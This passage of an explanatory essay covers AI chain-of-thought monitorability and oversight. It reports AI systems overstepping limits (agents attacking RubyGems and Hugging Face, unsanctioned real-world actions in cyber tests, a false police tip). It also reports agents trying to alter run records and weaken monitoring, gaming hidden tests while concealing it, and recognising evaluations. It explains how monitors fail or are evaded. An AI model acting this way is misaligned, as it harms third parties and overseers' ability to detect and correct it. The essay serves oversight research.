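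AISI's *Loss of Oversight* report followed in May. It draws on published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, states that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems, but that they rely on features future systems may not share, such as reasoning in text and a limited ability to recognise tests. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

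The experts disagreed about several of them. Some expected new designs to move reasoning from the text into hidden internal states, and others did not. They also disagreed on whether monitoring actions would then be enough to prevent harm. These are judgements about the future, so the report could not settle how fast the changes would come.

### GPT-6 Astra

One of the changes appeared within four months, in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026. Its *system card*, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, acknowledged that the chain of thought was harder to monitor than in earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the explanation that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

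Astra also had much more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When both models produced reasoning of the same length, Astra followed 60.9 per cent of instructions and Sol followed 16.1 per cent, according to the trade publication Forkast. The reassuring result from March no longer held about six months later.

Forkast also reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a design in which a model runs information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. In the staff list example, a model that used its 50 layers four times could follow a chain of 200 managers without writing down any names. Each repetition weakens the protection that came from the fixed number of layers.

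To measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, researchers often estimate its *time horizon*, the time that people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of tasks and put GPT-5.5 at about three minutes. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. For Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes and a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. At the earlier rate, the rise from GPT-5.5's figure to Astra's probable range would have taken about two to four years. The estimate for Astra is uncertain because it solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show its limit.

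AISI tested Astra before its release and also found it more opaque than its predecessors. According to The Stack, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the model could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning and had greater control over what appeared in that reasoning.

### What weakens monitorability

On 10 November OpenAI published a study of where these abilities come from. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two quantities, how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it controls the text when it has one:

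| Change in development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text after the initial training | Better reasoning without written steps |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without written steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the text |
| Training on text that other models wrote | Can increase control over the text |

The finding on reinforcement learning differs from the March result, in which this kind of training reduced control in one small model. The effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards.

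OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model could score highly on both without using them to hide anything. But developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction, because it is a basic reason models become more capable. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as it builds more intelligent systems.

### AISI's measurements of December 2026

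AISI published its own measurements on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked these properties in the models that AISI tests before release. They conclude that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

To test what models can do without writing out their work, the researchers gave them mathematics problems and let them write only the answer. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while none of the earlier models they tested had solved problems rated above about 6 minutes.

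Both numbers are estimates of difficulty and don't mean that Astra thought for 40 minutes, or that it could plan for 40 minutes in any other field without writing out its reasoning. Competition problems are short and have a definite answer, while an agent trying to do harm on a company's network would have to find out how the network works and react to surprises. Still, anyone relying on a chain-of-thought monitor now has to allow for much harder reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought.

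AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the test doesn't measure how often they would leave something out on their own, and AISI gives no figure for that. AISI also found that a monitor that sees only actions misses more with recent models than with earlier ones, though it still catches nearly everything that requires the most complex series of actions.

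Tests for misbehaviour may be getting less informative. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave in normal use.

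Overall, AISI judges that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and developers may have to act to stop it. For example, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes training models to be easier to monitor.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A language model that monitors another may share its blind spots. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

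In the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They also found that a language model grading other models' answers tends to favour models similar to itself, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

Suppose an agent finds a password in a shared folder and concludes that it is allowed to use it. A monitor built from the same model could read the transcript, follow the same argument and find nothing wrong. Reading the agent's chain of thought might not help, because the monitor would find the openly stated reasons convincing. Adding a second such monitor would help little, because the two would tend to fail together, as the independently written missile programs did.

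Both studies used exam questions and graded answers, so they don't directly measure how often a monitor misses a harmful action. A monitor's task is also easier than the agent's in some ways. For example, its instructions can state that agents may never use passwords they find, so the monitor only has to detect when an agent uses one.

An operator can choose a monitor from another developer, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this helps less with the best models. Using a different kind of evidence may help more. For example, a fixed rule that blocks any login with an unfamiliar password doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. A probe doesn't judge the agent's arguments either, but if the agent's network doesn't distinguish authorised logins from unauthorised ones, the probe may have nothing to detect, like the image monitor that couldn't tell dogs from cats.

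### Incidents that came to light late

A monitor is of little use if nobody runs it or acts on its results in time. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

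This case probably did not involve hidden reasoning. Submitting a web form is an ordinary action that appears in an agent's record, so a monitor could have found it without the chain of thought. But someone would have had to check the record soon after the evaluation, with instructions to look for contact with real people.

Other incidents had a similar delay. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, mentions that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that independent researchers discovered the attack only months later.

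AISI tested the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Although AISI specialises in monitorability, it had been running agents without live monitoring. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

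In another case, monitoring worked as intended. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, and while monitoring that use it observed unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not captured. According to a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. The monitoring did not depend on predicting the problem, because people were looking at the results and could stop the model.

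### The case that monitoring works well enough

People who think monitoring is good enough for now can cite such successes. Jordan Taylor, lead author of both AISI reports, said in May that, in his personal view, AIs that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning about these attempts was still transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

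A model can also become safer while becoming harder to monitor, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) points out. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the company's tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised task. OpenAI also monitors everything the model does internally, including its chain of thought, according to its safety overview.

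Whether this is enough depends on how the two trends combine. In an invented example, each model carries out a million tasks:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour | 100 cases | 40 cases |
| Monitor's recall | 90% | 60% |
| Cases caught | 90 | 24 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 16 |

The newer model misbehaves much less often, but its monitor misses more cases. The monitor would need 75 per cent recall to miss no more than before. The operator might still prefer the newer model, because it causes fewer incidents in total and some incidents do harm before anyone can react.

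The operator sees only the 24 cases caught. If it assumes that recall is still 90 per cent, it will estimate that there were about 27 cases and that the monitor missed 3, when the monitor actually missed 16. The number of alarms falls whether the model misbehaves less or the monitor catches less. To tell which has happened, the operator has to keep measuring recall with planted problems that resemble what a newer and more capable model would do.

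### The accountability case

O'Keefe and Winter instead object that unmonitorable models undermine accountability. They argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. On this view, even if a model rarely does harm, people must be able to find out what happened when it does.

The record of an agent's actions often leaves the most important questions open, such as why it acted. In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. If a badly designed test led agents to attack a company, the developer can change the test, but the same attack for some other purpose might be a reason to withdraw the model.

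The reasoning can also help to establish who is responsible. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. The developer has a partial defence if the agent's chain of thought refers to an ambiguous instruction from the customer, but the customer has a stronger claim if it shows that the agent understood the instruction and ignored it. With an unmonitorable model, both sides would have to argue from the deletion alone, and the developer would have a large advantage because it controls the model and can rerun it.

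A developer can reply that courts have always had to infer people's intentions from their actions, and that they can hold a company liable for a defective product without knowing anyone's intentions. The chain of thought may also be unfaithful, so a court that treated it as a confession could reach the wrong conclusion. These are good reasons to treat the text as one piece of evidence among several, but weaker reasons for not keeping it, because an investigator can still compare an unreliable record with the agent's actions. Interpretable designs might eventually provide a better record, but Steerling-8B's list of concepts, for example, doesn't show how the model reached a decision.

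Accountability also applies before anything goes wrong. The 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report this to the EU's AI Office. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, has since warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. A company that gives up some capability to keep its models monitorable could lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has more reason to accept that tradeoff if its competitors have to report the same measurements.

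## Designs that combine the two approaches

An organisation can use a readable model and an opaque one in the same system. People can rely on the readable model to show the real reason for a decision if it computes that decision, but if it only describes or checks what another model decided, someone has to test whether it is right.

### Rules for the easy cases

A black box may be the most accurate model overall and still be no better than a few simple rules on many of the cases. Wang (2018), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, proposed letting rules decide those cases. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, developed the idea further and added a version with linear models. With rules, a loan application goes through up to three steps:

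1. If it fits any rule in a positive set, the system approves it.
2. Otherwise, if it fits any rule in a negative set, the system refuses it.
3. Otherwise, the black box decides.

Training requires only past cases, their true outcomes and the black box's predictions for them, so a lender could build such rules around a vendor's secret model. The program looks for the rules with the lowest value of

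error of the whole system + θ₁ × number of conditions in the rules − θ₂ × transparency

where *transparency* is the share of cases that the rules decide. In an invented example, a black box is right about 80 per cent of 10,000 applications:

| Share decided by rules | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 80.0% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 80.0% |
| 70% | 2,090 | 79.1% |
| 100% | 2,300 | 77.0% |

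The rules make no more mistakes than the black box on the first 40 per cent of cases. How far the lender extends the rules beyond that depends on θ₂. Leaving aside the penalty for conditions, the 40 per cent version has the lower total when θ₂ is 0.02 (0.200 − 0.008 = 0.192, against 0.195 for the 70 per cent version). When θ₂ is 0.05, the 70 per cent version has the lower total (0.209 − 0.035 = 0.174, against 0.180 for the 40 per cent version).

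The rules compute the decision for everyone they cover, so those applicants can get an exact reason. The others are likely to be the hard cases. If the black box makes 1,200 errors on the last 3,000 applications, it accounts for 57 per cent of the errors in the 70 per cent version. Wang and Lin suggest adding an explanation layer for these cases, which again raises the question of whether the explanations are faithful to the black box. A lender whose additive model is only 0.002 behind in AUC, as on the home equity data, could avoid the problem by using that model instead of a black box.

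### An opaque benchmark or teacher

A lender can also train an opaque model as a benchmark, without deploying it, to measure how much accuracy a readable model gives up. The analyst trains both on the same data and compares them on new cases. If the gap is small, she deploys the readable model. If it is large, as on the coupon data, she looks at the cases where the two disagree and tries adding an input or a pair of inputs. She can't learn from the benchmark what is missing or whether any readable model could supply it.

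The opaque model can also act as a teacher, a method called *distillation*. It predicts a probability for every past case, and the analyst trains a readable *student* to match those probabilities instead of the real outcomes:

lowest Σ (teacher's probability − student's probability)² + penalty for complexity

Training an interpretable student model on a teacher model's predictions can help because single outcomes are noisy. If 20 similar borrowers each have a 10 per cent risk of default, the chance that none of them defaults is 12 per cent (0.9^20), and a student that learned only from their outcomes might treat such people as safe. A good teacher has also learned from other borrowers and may put the risk closer to 10 per cent. The teacher can also label people whose outcomes nobody knows, such as refused applicants, but those labels are guesses.

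The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If a neural network treated asthma as protective, its student would too, although an additive student would show the error in a graph that a doctor could correct. An additive student would lose any pattern that depends on three inputs at once.

A student model may have exactly the same formula as a surrogate fitted to explain the black box, but the student's formula produces the decision. When its output differs from the black box's, the decision may be worse, though the formula still correctly describes how it was made.

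### A readable monitor

With a readable monitor, an operator doesn't have to check one opaque network with another. To build one, the operator collects cases the opaque model got wrong and trains a short rule list or an additive model to recognise them from the inputs and the opaque model's output. For each new case, the monitor returns a verdict and the rule behind it, for example "hold any approval where the stated income has tripled within a year". The rule shows why the monitor flagged a case, but not how the opaque model reached its decision.

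Such a monitor can learn only from errors already found, so the operator still needs random audits to find others. It also needs named input features, which photographs and long agent transcripts don't have.

A monitor can be simple without being readable. A linear probe, for example, is a weighted sum of activations that usually have no names. Bakker and Anwar compared such a probe with a language model that read the text, testing how well each could predict from part of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe. On three sets of harmful requests, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers) was 68.5 to 74.1 per cent, against 63.8 to 68.1 per cent for the language model. So a simple formula can make a good monitor if it has access to the right information. Restricting it to named inputs may remove some of that information. For instance,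 a probe that used only the named concepts in Steerling-8B would be readable but could miss any kind of misbehaviour that the concept library leaves out.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Ordinary training shapes a language model's chain of thought only insofar as the text helps the model to a good answer. A monitor needs the text for something else, predicting what the model will do. In their October 2026 paper, Bakker and Anwar, with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the output that follows:

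1. The model answers the same prompt several times, writing a reasoning text and an output each time.
2. Software calculates how probable each output is after its own reasoning and after each of the other reasoning texts.
3. The reward is higher when an output is much more probable after its own reasoning than on average:

reward = (1 / length of output) × [ ln *P*(output after its own reasoning) − ln(average *P*(output) over all the reasoning texts) ]

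Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three other texts. The four probabilities average 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning is filler and the output has a probability of 0.3 after every text, the reward is zero.

The method treats roughly the most informative quarter of the texts for each prompt as equally good, so training concentrates on the rest. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by using a private code in which, say, "let me check" meant it was about to cheat.

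The researchers leave monitors out of the training so that the model has no particular monitor to evade. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* likewise warns about training against problematic reasoning. Earlier attempts to reward monitors' accuracy directly brought only small and inconsistent gains, and they require labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which don't exist for unforeseen problems. But keeping monitors away from the reasoning isn't always enough. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too.

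Bakker and Anwar tried to use further training to repair three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to reason briefly. Another language model rated how complete and legible its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and on difficult science questions the average had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The further training recovered 56 per cent of this loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss.

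The other two models had learned to conceal misbehaviour. A coding model wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning didn't mention this. A customer-support model denied product defects after training on invented documents that also described a monitor and the threat of shutdown.

| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
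| Rate of misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Monitor's recall | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Missed cases per 100 outputs | 85 | 17 | 34 | 2 |

The last row is calculated from the other two, and for the support model it counts only conversations about defective products. In the coding test, the monitor's false positive rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Rewarding the model only for writing more raised recall to just 3.9 per cent, so the extra length doesn't explain the result. Without the penalty for changed outputs, recall reached 54.5 per cent, but the false positive rate rose to 20.1 per cent and far fewer programs were correct.

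The models misbehaved less even though the reward did not directly favour good behaviour. A model can make its reasoning more informative by admitting what it is about to do, or by switching to behaviour it already describes plainly. The coding model mostly switched, writing reasoning that led to correct programs. The method also helped with models that no one had made worse beforehand. On one set of harmful requests, a language-model monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent.

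A model might earn the reward by copying its final answer into its reasoning. When the researchers removed such copies, the monitoring results hardly changed. But the reward concerns what a model does, so reasoning that fully describes a bank transfer could earn it without mentioning why the model is making the transfer. The monitor also has to understand the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that information about the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

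The reasoning text in this design helps compute the decision, though much of the computation happens inside the network's layers and doesn't appear in the text. After the new training, cutting the text short affected the outcome more than before in the coding and support tests, but not on the harmful requests. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating in code. Nobody yet knows how well the gains would hold up under further training or against a model that tries to evade monitoring, and the method would be expensive for agents that take many steps.

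### A sparse copy of a dense model

Because retraining a model changes it, a developer who wants to understand an existing model can train a readable copy beside it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a weight-sparse transformer, which has few enough connections for people to trace. They linked it to an ordinary, dense model through *bridges*, small mappings that convert internal values between the two networks at each stage of the computation.

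Training adjusts the bridges to translate accurately between the dense and sparse models in both directions. It also runs mixed computations, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and adjusts the sparse model until their outputs match the dense model's. Researchers can then find the sparse circuit for a task, change one of its values and translate that change back to the dense model. If the sparse model works like the dense one, the dense model's behaviour should change as researchers would expect from the circuit.

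Gao and colleagues report two such tests, both on a dense model with only four layers. In the first, the model was completing a string that began with a double quotation mark. When they changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark, the model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second, they tried to make the model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", since a "while" line in Python must end with a colon. The model became more likely to add the colon, but the effect was weaker. They call the results preliminary and consistent with at least partial success.

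The copy learns to match another model's outputs, as a distilled student does, but the original stays in use and the copy only describes it. Every circuit in the copy therefore needs a test like these before anyone relies on it. Because sparse models take so much compute, the researchers suggest training a copy only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

### Scientist AI

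Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a different kind of guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* would be non-agentic, meaning that it makes predictions without pursuing goals, and it would withhold approval when another AI proposed an action that was too risky. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail:

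1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. A web page that calls a drug safe becomes a record that its author said so, which the model has to explain instead of imitate.
2. Given a proposed action, an *Explainer* suggests hypotheses in ordinary language, and a *Predictor* estimates how likely they are and how likely harm would be if they were true.
3. A guardrail blocks the action if it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount α.

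Suppose an agent wants to install a software update. The Predictor gives a 20 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the update disables an error log. It puts the risk of serious damage at 11 per cent if that is true and 1 per cent if it is not, so the total is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3 per cent. If the risk without the update is 1 per cent, the log-odds rise by

ln(0.03 / 0.97) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 1.12

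and the guardrail blocks the update if α is 1. An engineer can see that the error log accounts for most of the risk and check whether the update really disables it.

The hypotheses therefore help to compute the guardrail's verdict, while the agent's own decision remains opaque. The verdict isn't fully readable either, because the Predictor is a neural network that can answer without hypotheses, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it might contain beliefs that are not expressed in words. Small risks can also add up. Ten actions that each raise the log-odds by 0.9 would all pass individually, so the series as a whole needs a separate limit.

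The main safety argument is that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that hides danger:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would usually take many coordinated underestimates of risk. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. But they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

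They imagine a chatbot's guardrail that has to make 10,000 mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the probability of making them all is 10^−20,000. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, although the theorem does not. In Knight and Leveson's missile experiment, programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. A single misunderstanding of what counts as harm could cause thousands of wrong verdicts at once.

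By late 2026 Scientist AI was still mainly a design. The 2026 paper gives requirements for rewriting the data but no finished algorithm, and leaves testing to future work. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build the system, had about 40 staff in July, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). LawZero's immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In September it announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
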